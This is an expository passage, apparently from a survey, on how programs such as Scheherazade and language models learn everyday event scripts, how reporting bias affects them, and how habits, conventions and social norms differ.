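Scheherazade relies on the assumption that people mention important actions more often than unimportant ones. The bank's door is a good test because opening it is necessary but hardly worth telling. Nine mentions were enough to make it an event, since the program needs only about four similar steps. A step that one writer in thirty mentions would usually be lost, because it would occur about twice in 60 stories and have only about a 14% chance of four or more mentions. A necessary step that most people leave out therefore enters the graph only if enough writers are unusually thorough.

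Setting a minimum number of mentions is more useful than ranking claims by how often they are mentioned. Gordon and Van Durme describe a test of 480 general claims that a program called KNEXT extracted from text. People found claims more acceptable if KNEXT had extracted them more than once, but further repetition made little difference.

Li nevertheless uses mentions to rank events by typicality, with a method he calls EventRank. It adapts PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. EventRank imagines someone wandering through the plot graph, who usually follows an arrow to the next event but sometimes jumps to any event in the graph. Jumps are more likely to land on events that many stories mention. After the last event, the wanderer returns to the start. An event's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there, which the program finds by solving

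x = [λA + (1 − λ)B] x

Here x is the list of scores, A contains the probabilities of following each arrow, and B contains the probabilities of each jump and lowers the weight of events that exclude each other. The number λ is the share of moves that follow arrows, which Li set to 0.7 for the bank robbery.

He then scaled the scores so that the median event scores 1. Opening the door scores 0.93. Waiting in line scores 1.57, although only six of the 60 stories mention it, which puts it above demanding money (1.37) and pulling out the gun (1.13). It probably scores so high because of its position in the graph, since the method favours events on which many paths converge.

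Li uses the scores to shorten generated stories. He keeps the most typical events, so that readers can follow the story, and adds the least typical ones to make it interesting. His least typical events include Sally crying and John driving to the bank, although by the scores he prints, John giving Sally the bag should be on the list instead of the drive. The scores don't distinguish an unusual event from an ordinary one that people don't bother to report. Sally may rarely cry in the stories because bank tellers seldom cry in a robbery, or because writers concentrate on the robber. The drive is probably rare because it is dull or because many stories start later.

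Once an event is in the graph, the program can make the opposite mistake and require a step that people sometimes skip. Any event that is neither optional nor excluded happens in every complete run, however few writers mentioned it. This correctly offsets the reporting bias for the door, but it may be wrong for the queue, because a robber could walk straight up to the counter. The judges who edited the generated stories often deleted both steps, but their edits don't distinguish a step that is wrong about robberies from one that is only tedious to read.

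The omitted steps matter because Li and colleagues want scripts both for telling stories and for virtual agents and robots that carry out everyday tasks with people. A story about going to a bank is usually better without the step of opening the door, but a robot has to open it to get in. Gordon and Van Durme also point out that how often text mentions something is sometimes more useful than how often it is true. For example, a program that reads that John is a person should infer that he probably has a job, not that he has skin cells.

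Omissions also make it hard to put obvious steps in order. If writers mention the door and the queue independently, the expected number of stories with both is 60 × (9/60) × (6/60), or 0.9. Scheherazade needs at least three stories that agree before it accepts an order at its usual thresholds. It therefore has to order the two steps through a third event that enough stories mention, such as entering. It can learn that people open the door before they enter and wait in line after they enter.

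The most misleading omissions involve two events that almost always happen together. Li noticed that workers describing a restaurant tended to mention either finding a table or sitting down, because one almost always follows the other. In one of the paper's two example stories about fast food, John "sits down", and in the other, Mary "finds a seat".

In an invented example, 12 of 30 stories mention only finding a table, 12 mention only sitting down, 2 mention both and 4 mention neither. The mutual information is about 0.20 nats, well above the 0.05 threshold that Li used for the bank robbery. The terms for stories with only one of the two events add up to 0.38, which is positive. The program would therefore record that customers who find a table never sit down.

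Writers also begin and end their stories at different points, so fewer stories contain any given pair of events near the start or end. This leaves the graph of the date at the cinema with too few links at both ends.

The graph also contains a mutual exclusion that may come from where writers ended their stories. Meeting Sally at the cinema excludes going home, because stories with that meeting usually end with a goodbye there. John and Sally presumably both go home afterwards, so the exclusion is correct only if "go home" means going home together.

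### Ways to recover missing steps

Combining many stories can fill in steps that individual writers leave out. In the parts of the two fast-food stories that Li and colleagues print, neither John nor Mary pays for or collects the food before eating it. The graph includes both events because other workers mentioned them. But combining stories can't restore a step that nearly all writers leave out.

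Asking writers to include every step only partly solves the problem. Li's workers mentioned either finding a table or sitting down, but not both, so he used these two events in the instructions as an example of what not to omit. He reports that this had a limited effect but gives no figures. The Saarland group got more explicit stories by asking people to write as if for a child, but even a willing writer may not notice a step that is too familiar.

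Other people could be asked to add the missing steps, but readers are not good at noticing them. In memory experiments by Bower and colleagues, students wrote down script actions that they had never read. The judges in Li's editing test added few sentences to the human-written stories, but their task was to make the stories coherent, so this doesn't show how many missing steps they would have found if they had looked for them.

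Asking workers what could go wrong is more promising. Li and colleagues mention another team that asked workers how a script can be violated, and suggest using such questions to learn unusual variations. The answers could also reveal ordinary steps. For example, if a worker writes that the door was locked, we can infer that people normally open it. Gordon and Van Durme propose asking people to rate how often things actually happen. Ratings could correct the estimated frequency of a known event, but somebody has to mention a step before anyone can rate it.

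Ordinary text contains similar clues. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal what a speaker takes for granted. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people use money to buy things, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. These sentences are informative because they report an exception. Scheherazade's rule of one verb per sentence makes the stories easy to parse, but it discourages such sentences and so removes some of the best evidence of unstated steps.

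Recording what people do captures the obvious steps that they leave out of stories. The logs of *The Restaurant Game* contain about 85 actions per visit, whereas the fast-food stories have seven or eight steps each. The comparison is inexact because the restaurants are different and the game also records idle clicking, but a player who wants to sit at a table has to do so on the screen, so the log includes that step. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that programs might also learn mundane actions from video, but they did not test this.

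Video would have problems too. It would show people blinking and breathing, so a program would need to decide which actions belong to a script. It would also miss whatever happened before and after filming, and people may be less willing to be filmed in private moments than to write about them. Decisions, such as choosing a meal, might not be visible.

The remaining possibility is to infer missing steps from causes. If a customer is eating at a table, she must have sat down or stood beside it, and a program with this information could supply the step. But Li found that people leave out the most obvious causes and effects, so a program can't easily learn them from the stories. He discusses one theory of causation that compares how likely an effect is with and without its supposed cause. In the invented restaurant example, sitting down is mentioned in 2 of the 14 stories that mention finding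 a table (14%) and 12 of the 16 that don't (75%). By this comparison, finding a table would seem to prevent people from sitting.

More text may not help either. Li and colleagues describe another team's attempt to learn causal relations from personal stories on blogs. Increasing the collection from one million stories to ten million produced no statistically significant improvement. Causal knowledge from another source could fill in physical necessities such as the door. It would be less useful for customs such as tipping, because eating a meal does not physically require leaving a tip.

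### Whether language models overcome the bias

Large language models learn from far more text than any script collection contains, and they can combine indirect clues from many sentences, so a model might learn that people breathe even if few writers say so. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, examined this possibility by repeating and extending Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons with early models. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a missing word in a sentence, and GPT-2 and similar models, which continue a text.

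For the first test, they estimated from published statistics, mostly about the United States, how often people do various things in a lifetime or have them happen to them. They compared these frequencies with counts from web text and with the scores that the models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". They measured the distance from the real frequencies with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

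| Source | Distance from real frequencies |
|---|---|
| Counts from web text | 2.94 |
| RoBERTa | 3.08 |
| BERT | 3.77 |
| GPT-2 | 3.77 |

The models' estimates were further from reality than the raw counts. Unlike the raw counts, the models gave every action some probability, and they were more accurate for blinking and eating. But they were less accurate for thinking and breathing, and they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. When BERT filled the gap in "The person ___", it gave "died" and "dies" a combined probability of 22%. Shwartz and Choi suspect that this reflects BERT's training on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as murder and arrest.

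Shwartz and Choi note that a model's scores are not frequencies, although researchers often use them to judge what is plausible. A high score for "died" may partly reflect how well the word fits the sentence, so the distances in the table are only a rough measure of what the models had learned about life.

The second test is closer to a script because models must predict what happens next. After a man turned on a faucet, one model continued with water running in a steady stream, a step that a human writer would probably leave out. A version of GPT-2 continued with the man's blood spraying everywhere. On questions with two possible causes or effects, the best model chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer.

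Shwartz and Choi also tried Gordon and Van Durme's idea of learning from disappointed expectations. For each possible answer, they had the model score an extra sentence saying that, surprisingly, the expected outcome did not happen. If the model rated that sentence plausible, the outcome was probably the normal one. The extra sentences made four of the five models less accurate and raised the fifth's accuracy by only one percentage point. The models associated onions with watering eyes, for example, but often ignored the word "not", so they rated it plausible that a cook had run out of onions and yet, surprisingly, his eyes did not water.

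In a third test, BERT and RoBERTa had to supply missing colours in sentences from Wikipedia. They were right 49% to 56% of the time, and further training on more than a million such sentences raised this to between 68% and 70%. Shwartz and Choi found this encouraging, but warned that the sentences favour the unusual and include, for example, a blue cat. Training on more text can therefore make a model better at predicting what people write without making it more accurate about what happens.

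These results come from models released in 2018 and 2019, and Shwartz and Choi did not settle how a model's size and training text affect the bias. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that followed. The tests also covered single actions, outcomes and colours, so they don't show whether a model can produce all the steps of a routine.

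## What large language models know of everyday routines

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of text. It doesn't contain a list of the events in a pharmacy visit that anyone could look up, so researchers have to infer what it has learned from tests. The tests cover four abilities:

- listing the steps of a routine, such as everything that happens between entering the pharmacy and leaving it
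- putting the steps in order, so that the pharmacist checks the prescription before handing over the medicine
- judging which event is more typical, such as paying by card or paying entirely in coins
- telling an unlikely event, such as a tourist paying for a stranger's medicine, from an impossible one, such as the medicine paying for itself

Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on another. The earliest test measured none of them directly.

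### Guessing a missing event

Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015), in *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, returned to the narrative cloze, in which a program guesses an event that someone has removed from a chain. They argued that this is the same problem as predicting a word from its neighbours, and tried a small forerunner of today's language models on it. The model represents each event as a list of numbers and combines the lists of the last two or four events into a single list, s. The probability that event e comes next is

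p(e) = exp(t · s + b) / (sum of the same expression over all events)

Here t is the list of numbers for event e, and t · s is large when e fits the preceding events. The number b raises or lowers the probability of e regardless of the preceding events. To fill a gap, the program puts each of 12,452 events in it and ranks them by the probability of the resulting chain.

Rudinger and colleagues trained the model on 16.7 million chains from the *New York Times* and tested it on 17,836 gaps:

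| Method | Average rank of the missing event | Missing event among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 292 | 36.6% |
| Most frequent events, ignoring the chain | 400 | 29.5% |
| Probability of one event given another | 868 | 29.8% |
| PMI, the score Chambers and Jurafsky used | 1,115 | 11.6% |

Surprisingly, a program that ignores the story and always guesses the most common events (second row) did much better than PMI. PMI discounts common events, which are often the right answer. Yet it finds events that look like parts of a script. For eating, its best matches included tasting, smelling, cooking and serving.

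Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models learn scripts better than the older methods or the narrative cloze is a poor test of script knowledge. Simply guessing the most frequent events also scores well, which suggests that the test is at least part of the problem. There is no human score on the test to compare with.

### Listing the steps

Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, gave GPT-2, BART and T5 the harder task of writing an entire event sequence description for a named situation, using 16 different wordings of the request. BART and T5 produced nothing useful. GPT-2 produced lists, but in one of them the cake was baked, cooled and served before it went into the oven. GPT-2 did better when the request included the first two steps, although in one such list flour was then added by hand repeatedly.

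The researchers next trained the models further on lists from DeScript, the Saarland group's collection, and tested them on situations they had held back. They also added three filters, which removed steps that seemed to belong to another situation, deleted exact repeats and corrected the order. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with texts that people wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover seven ways of wording the input:

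| Version of GPT-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No further training | 3.1–6.2 |
| Same design, trained only on DeScript lists | 14.4–19.3 |
| Normal GPT-2, trained further on DeScript lists | 30.7–32.4 |
| The same, with the three filters | 32.5–35.2 |

The middle two rows differ only in whether the model was trained on ordinary text before it was trained on the lists. That earlier training raised the score by about 14 points, so GPT-2 had learned something useful from ordinary text that it couldn't turn into a list without examples, though some of the gain may come only from better English.

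Two of the researchers also checked 140 lists by hand, without knowing which version had produced them. These are averages over the seven wordings:

| | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that belong to the situation | 80% | 85% |
| Neighbouring steps in the right order | 79% | 87% |
| Missing steps (1 = almost none, 4 = severe) | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The filters can delete or move steps but can't add missing ones. A score of 2.7 is close to 3, which meant notable gaps. The hand ratings deserve more weight than BLEU, which didn't correlate significantly with any of them. The comparison doesn't include lists written by people, so it is hard to know how many of these faults the judges would also have found in a careful human list.

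For 14 situations outside DeScript, 77% of the steps the model generated were relevant, and 83% of neighbouring pairs were in the right order. All the steps for going to a club to dance were relevant, but only 42% of those for making ginger paste were. For surfing the internet, the model generated steps about driving to the beach and renting a surfboard.

Later projects added conditions to the routine, such as baking a cake without eggs. Yuan and colleagues built a dataset of such scripts, CoScript, in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Specificity* (2024), they used a large model to generate more scripts than they needed, filtered them and trained a smaller model on the rest. The same paper criticises CoScript for containing too few specific constraints to resemble complex requests. *PlaSma* (2023) also trained small models on a large model's output, and attributes the growing interest in this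 approach to the cost and difficulty of collecting human-written data at scale. Scheherazade would need a new set of stories to learn how to bake a cake without eggs. Generating the scripts avoids that expense, but the smaller model then learns from another model's text about baking instead of from people's own accounts.

### Putting steps in order

Sancheti and Rudinger's last filter works a little like Scheherazade. A classifier they trained on pairs of steps from DeScript predicts which of every two steps in a list comes first. It was right about 84% of the time in situations it had not been trained on. The program draws an arrow for each prediction and then sorts the steps to follow the arrows. This fails if the arrows form a loop, as they did for about a third of GPT-2's lists, and the program kept those lists in their original order. Li's integer programming handles this problem better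 because it drops the weakest links and keeps the others.

The filter also forces every list into a single order, as alignment did. *proScript* (2021) avoids this by having a language model write a graph. Given a situation and the number of events to generate, the model writes the events and the arrows between them in DOT, a text notation for drawing graphs. It can leave two events without an arrow between them. The researchers also trained the model on 130,000 sets of instructions from the how-to website WikiHow. In a simpler version of the task, the model receives the events and only has to supply the arrows. About 99% of its answers in this version were valid DOT, so a computer could read them, but the order of events could still be wrong. The arrows are equivalent to precedence relations, but the graph has no mutual exclusions or optional events, so it doesn't rule out a customer paying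 twice.

A more recent study, *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (Nour, McNamee and colleagues, 2025), found some information about the order of events in a model that had not been trained to order them. In the study, 1,100 people retold Cinderella and described a typical daily routine. An OpenAI model converted each sentence into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Nour and colleagues then found the direction in these numbers that leads from words like "start" and "beginning" to words like "end" and "finish", and measured how far along it each sentence lay.

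Sentences from later in a description tended to lie closer to "end", with a correlation of 0.43 for daily routines and 0.25 for Cinderella. Like Modi and Titov's scores, this measure always places one of two events first. The correlations are moderate, so the direction roughly separates early events from late ones but would be a poor guide to whether a customer pays before or after the cashier hands over the food.

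The tests of GPT-2 say little about how well current models list and order steps. The studies of typicality and possibility include newer ones.

### Judging which event is more typical

*Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,354 examples, each with one event, a typical follow-up and a less typical one. For example, people who thank their boss usually mean it and are seldom in tears. GPT-4o wrote most of the follow-ups, and the researchers checked and corrected the less typical ones. They asked 330 people in the United States how likely each follow-up was in general, with three people rating each one, and asked language models the same questions.

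They tested two sizes each of GPT-5.4, Llama-3.1, Olmo-3, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Some models answered directly, some reasoned step by step first, and for some the researchers calculated which answer made the follow-up most probable. This gave 28 setups in all. To measure agreement between each setup and the majority of the human raters, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

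κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 for both kinds of follow-up, with 0.43 for typical and 0.51 for less typical ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 also stayed above 0.3 for both, but Olmo, Qwen and Gemma did not, even with reasoning. Chi and colleagues conclude that people and language models mostly disagree about which events are typical.

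That conclusion may be too strong, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers fall into one category. Suppose the model and the raters each call 90% of the events likely. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they agreed on 90%, kappa would be only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. With answers split evenly between likely and unlikely, the same kappa would mean agreement on about 72%. Chi and colleagues calculated kappa separately for the typical follow-ups, most of which people presumably called likely, so a kappa of 0.43 for these could go with fairly high agreement. The majority judgment of three people is also a noisy standard.

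Their consistency test doesn't have this weakness. They asked about the same follow-ups twice, once in general terms and once about a named person in a short conversation. Apart from GPT-5.4 with reasoning, no setup gave the same rating more than 80% of the time for both kinds of follow-up, and people were much more consistent. A model that changes its rating when a question mentions Anahita instead of "someone" doesn't have a stable estimate of how common the event is.

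Chi and colleagues also studied what listeners conclude when a speaker mentions something obvious. If someone says that Anahita thanked her boss "and hey, guess what, she meant it", people infer that she usually doesn't mean it. Including a step that writers normally leave out can therefore add meaning. Only six of the 28 model setups showed both this inference and the opposite one, in which hearing about an unusual event makes it seem more usual for that person. Four of the six used larger models with step-by-step reasoning.

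*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), a study of graded plausibility, gives a better picture of the newest models. The researchers had six models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Qwen3 and Ministral-3) write sets of four sentences in which only the person changes. In their example, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

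In a single attempt, GPT-5.1 produced a set that met every requirement for 28% of the 60 verbs. This rose to 75% when it revised its sets using comments from a second model. A set could fail without a mistake about plausibility, because the requirements also covered whether a reader could recognise the four people in a photograph. GPT-5.1 was also the main judge of the sets.

The researchers checked the models' judgements against those of eight psycholinguistics students, who each rated 120 of the sentences. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, but the other four models did not. Even the best model labelled only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences correctly, though the students also disagreed most about cases near the boundary.

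The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of judgement. Baghel and colleagues used events involving anything from a goalie to a ballerina, with long instructions written by specialists, whereas Chi and colleagues mostly compared pairs of quite plausible events. Learning a script more often requires judging between plausible events. For example, taking the receipt and asking the pharmacist a question are both plausible, and a program has to decide which is a normal part of a pharmacy visit.

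### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

A model that assigns a probability to every sentence should give an impossible event a lower one than an event that is merely unusual. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested this with sentences that differ in a single word. These are the endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…":

| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the rest of the sentence |
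|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

They compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to such sentences in English, and also tested the models with Mandarin training on Mandarin sentences. The models came from ten families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo, and had been trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The models generally gave the sentence with the doctor a higher probability than the one with the stamp. But when the possible word was unrelated to the topic and the impossible word was related, as with "guest" and "medication", every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Human readers in an earlier study had rated the impossible English sentences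 as clearly less plausible.

This is probably because words on the same topic tend to occur together, so a model gives them high probabilities whether or not the sentence makes sense. Larger models did not solve the problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of the Pythia model throughout training, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On the hardest comparison, none did better than chance, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on.

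The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a thing does what only a living being can do, and it uses just 154 pairs of English sentences for each comparison and 57 in Mandarin. It also measures the probability of a sentence, which depends on much more than whether the event could happen. Common words, for example, raised a sentence's probability.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore looked inside the models. They used four categories, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink: ice is probable, snow is improbable, fire is impossible and "yesterday" is inconceivable. Their method has three stages:

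1. They give the model two matched sentences from different categories and record the numbers inside it when it reaches the full stop.
2. They subtract one set of numbers from the other and average the result over many pairs. This gives a direction, v, which separates the two categories.
3. For a new pair of sentences, with internal numbers r₁ and r₂, they calculate r₁ · v and r₂ · v. The sentence with the larger result is the one they assign to the first category.

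They tested versions of GPT-2, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and often much better. This held for misleading pairs from the collection that Michaelov and colleagues used for English. The method worked less well in smaller models.

The directions also matched the judgements of ordinary people. Lepori and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict what share of participants would call an event possible, and tested each prediction on an event that they had left out of the fitting. They print these examples for Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters:

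| Someone is about to… | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers chose these examples, but the directions also did better than sentence probability across the full sets of events. Both studies can be right, because a model can contain information about what is possible while its word predictions depend mostly on topic and frequency. A first experiment by Lepori and colleagues suggests that changing a model's internal numbers along these directions also changes what it writes. This does not yet show that a model uses the information when it writes out a routine.

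### A daily routine from ten lists

Nour and colleagues needed a standard daily routine against which to compare their participants' descriptions. They didn't derive it from the descriptions. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in this way:

1. They asked it ten separate times to list the main events in the daily routine of an average person, with one sentence per event.
2. For every pair of sentences in the ten lists, they asked the same model whether the two described the same event. They asked three times and averaged the answers.
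3. They grouped the sentences with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many matches inside them and few between them.
4. They kept a group as an event if it appeared in at least seven of the ten lists.
5. They put the events in the order that occurred most often.

The result has eleven events: waking up, washing and dressing, breakfast, the journey to work or school, work or study, breaks, lunch, the journey home, dinner, winding down and going to sleep. GPT-4o-mini also wrote a description of each event. Some of the descriptions read like advice, such as sleeping seven to nine hours and setting goals before bed.

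The procedure resembles Scheherazade's but improves on it by placing no restrictions on how people write, since a language model can compare whole sentences even when their grammar differs.

The main difference is that the sixty Mechanical Turk stories record what many people chose to mention, while the ten lists come from one model and differ only because the program picks its words partly at random. Agreement among the lists therefore shows how reliably GPT-4o-mini produces the same steps, and isn't evidence that seven in ten people eat breakfast.

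The rule for keeping events is also much stricter than Scheherazade's, which roughly requires a step to appear in at least four of 60 stories. A step that a tenth of workers mention has about an 86% chance of meeting that requirement. With GPT-4o-mini, an event must appear in at least seven of ten lists. An event that the model includes in half of its lists has only a 17% chance of being kept, and one that it includes in a tenth has practically no chance. The method therefore keeps a common core of events and removes almost all variation, including any alternatives that a plot graph would record as mutually exclusive, and keeping a single order removes the remaining variation.

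This suited Nour and colleagues, who wanted one fixed sequence. They also had some evidence that the sequence fits how people describe their days, since participants moved forwards through the eleven events more often than backwards. But GPT-4o-mini had also matched each participant's sentence to one of the events or to none. The test can support the order of the events, but it can't reveal a common event missing from the list.

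Starting from the participants' own sentences would have caused other problems. When the researchers grouped the Cinderella sentences with a standard clustering program, the number and size of the groups changed markedly with the program's settings.

### What a plot graph still adds

Language models cover far more situations than any collection of plot graphs, because each graph covers one situation and needs its own set of stories. A model can list the steps of a situation that no researcher has named, and it can respond to a new condition, such as a customer who has left their prescription at home. The pharmacy graph can represent that case only because enough stories included it.

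A plot graph is easier to inspect and repair than a language model. Anyone can read its events and arrows, delete a wrong arrow, and know exactly which sequences become legal. Guzdial corrected a learned graph this way for the game about the date. A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times and look for patterns, but Chi and colleagues found that small changes in wording alter the answers. Directions like those of Lepori and colleagues allow some inspection, but only of broad categories such as improbable and impossible.

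Scheherazade also always follows the constraints in its graph. If the pharmacy graph requires the check before the delivery, every sequence Scheherazade generates will follow that order, whereas a language model may follow it in one list and not in the next. However, the graph's rules may be wrong or incomplete. Scheherazade does avoid one error that Michaelov and colleagues found, because the graph's events come from sentences that several people wrote. It won't generate an event in which medicine pays for itself, although it can put possible events in an order that makes no sense.

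The third advantage is that the source is known, though it can still be biased. For each event in a plot graph, a researcher can look up which stories mentioned it and how many writers put it before another event. This shows which steps few writers mention, such as opening the bank's door. Nobody can trace GPT-4o-mini's description of breakfast to particular people this way.

A language model's breadth probably matters most for a storyteller that has to handle any request. A plot graph is better where the situation is fixed and doing the steps in the wrong order would cause harm, or where the aim is to study what a particular group of people takes for granted. A language model could also help build a plot graph by grouping the steps of crowdsourced stories, the stage where Scheherazade loses the most information, and by proposing steps that the writers left out. People would then need to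 confirm the proposed steps, since a model's suggestion is not evidence that anyone does them.

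## How a usual sequence differs from a social norm

In the pharmacy graph, one arrow leads from checking the prescription to handing over the medicine, and another from taking the receipt to leaving. Scheherazade would draw both arrows because most writers tell the events in that order. But people follow the two sequences for different reasons. A pharmacist who skips the check may lose her licence, while a customer who skips the receipt only goes home without it. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have studied why people follow such sequences, mostly separately from the research on learning scripts.

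### Habits and conventions

A habit is something people do regularly whether or not others do it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Almost everyone does it, but each person would keep doing it if others stopped. A pattern of behaviour can therefore be very common without being a norm.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in his 1969 book *Convention*. On his account, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if its members follow it, expect each other to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. Conventions solve coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to achieve this. Driving on the left is an example, and greetings are another. Suppose two people meet and each can bow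 or offer a hand. With invented numbers for how well the greeting goes for you, the choice looks like this:

| | The other bows | The other offers a hand |
|---|---|---|
| You bow | 2 | 0 |
| You offer a hand | 0 | 2 |

A group could have settled on either greeting, but once it has chosen one, nobody gains by switching alone, because the best choice is always to match the others. Bicchieri also counts traffic rules and etiquette as conventions, and notes that following them doesn't conflict with a person's own interests.

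### What most people do and what they approve of

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most other people do, which gives a person evidence about what is likely to work. An injunctive norm is what most other people approve or disapprove of, which helps the person predict how they will react. They argued that earlier studies had found mixed evidence for the power of norms partly because researchers had not distinguished the two.

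Litter is a useful test because the two norms can conflict. Most people disapprove of littering, but a floor covered in litter shows that many people do it anyway. In one of Cialdini's studies, in a public parking garage, people who parked when it was clean were significantly less likely to litter than those who parked when it was dirty (Indiana Public Media, 2019). Drawing people's attention to the litter made them more likely to add to it.

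People presumably disapproved of littering just as much on the dirty days, so disapproval alone can't explain the difference. A driver might have reasoned that one more piece of paper does little harm on a dirty floor, which would explain the difference without any norm. That explanation fits the effect of attention less well, because the floor was equally dirty whether or not anyone pointed to it. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter on this research, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues again found that the state of the surroundings affected littering, and that a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more.

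A follow-up, *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, compared the two kinds of norm directly. People who were reminded that others disapprove of littering littered less in both clean and littered places, even after they had left the place where they were reminded. Drawing their attention to what others did had a much less general effect. If this holds beyond littering, knowing only what most people do is a poor guide to how someone will behave when the surroundings change.

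A script learned from stories is at best an imperfect record of descriptive norms, because writers leave things out. The two kinds of norm mostly agree in a pharmacy, but they differ in a culture Bicchieri describes, where the law forbids bribing officials and many people condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and people tolerate it. A program that collected stories there about applying for a permit could learn the bribe as an ordinary event between filling in the form and receiving the stamp.

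### Social norms as expectations

Some authors simply identify norms with recurring patterns of behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes, while others look only at people's beliefs about what they ought to do. Bicchieri rejects both and defines a social norm by what people expect of each other. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members meet these conditions:

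- **Contingency.** They know that the rule exists and that it applies to this kind of situation.
- **Conditional preference.** They prefer to follow the rule, provided that the two expectations below are in place.
- **Empirical expectations.** They believe that enough other people follow it.
- **Normative expectations.** They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't.

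The punishments are informal and range from gossip to exclusion from the group. Laws differ because they are written down and officials enforce them.

Bicchieri also separates social norms from conventions by the problem they solve. Suppose that you and another customer reach the pharmacy counter together, and each of you can wait or push ahead. These invented numbers show what each outcome is worth to you:

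| | The other waits | The other pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 3 | 0 |
| You push ahead | 4 | 1 |

You and the other customer each do better by pushing ahead, whatever the other does. But you each get 1 if you both push and 3 if you both wait. Bicchieri calls this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests conflict and they can also gain by cooperating.

Suppose both customers expect people to wait and to resent anyone who doesn't, and this resentment lowers a customer's payoff by 2. Pushing past someone who waits then yields only 4 − 2 = 2, so waiting is better. If the other customer pushes, pushing is still better, since 1 is more than 0. Each customer now does best by matching the other, as in the greeting. In Bicchieri's terms, the norm has turned a mixed-motive game into a coordination game. This works only while people expect enough others to follow the rule. Otherwise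 they return to the original game.

Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than Cialdini and colleagues do. She applies it only to fashions and other behaviour that people adopt because they want to do as others do. Brushing one's teeth is a descriptive norm in Cialdini's sense, but for Bicchieri it is only a shared habit.

Bicchieri's definition makes norms hard to learn by watching people. Many norms forbid something, such as staring at a passer-by or touching a near-stranger during a conversation. When such a norm works, nobody does the forbidden thing, so an observer can't tell whether people avoid it or have never wanted to do it. Bicchieri concludes that one has to find out what people believe and expect. Stories about a pharmacy leave out the same information. Few writers will mention a customer reading the label on a stranger's medicine or a customer whistling in the queue.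 The graph would contain neither, so it would not show that most people object only to the first.

A norm can even shape behaviour that looks nothing like it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. Nobody was seen returning a favour, yet the night-time repairs only make sense if people recognised a duty to return favours. A program that learned the script of mending a roof from these people would learn that it is done at night, but not the duty that explains why.

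### Moral and conventional rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel studied another distinction, between conventional and moral rules, by asking children about wrongdoing. A typical question is whether it would be all right to call a teacher by her first name, or to hit another child, if the school allowed it. Children tend to accept the first and reject the second, because hitting hurts someone whatever the school has decided. Turiel calls the rule about names conventional, because it depends on an authority or an agreement, and the rule about hitting moral.

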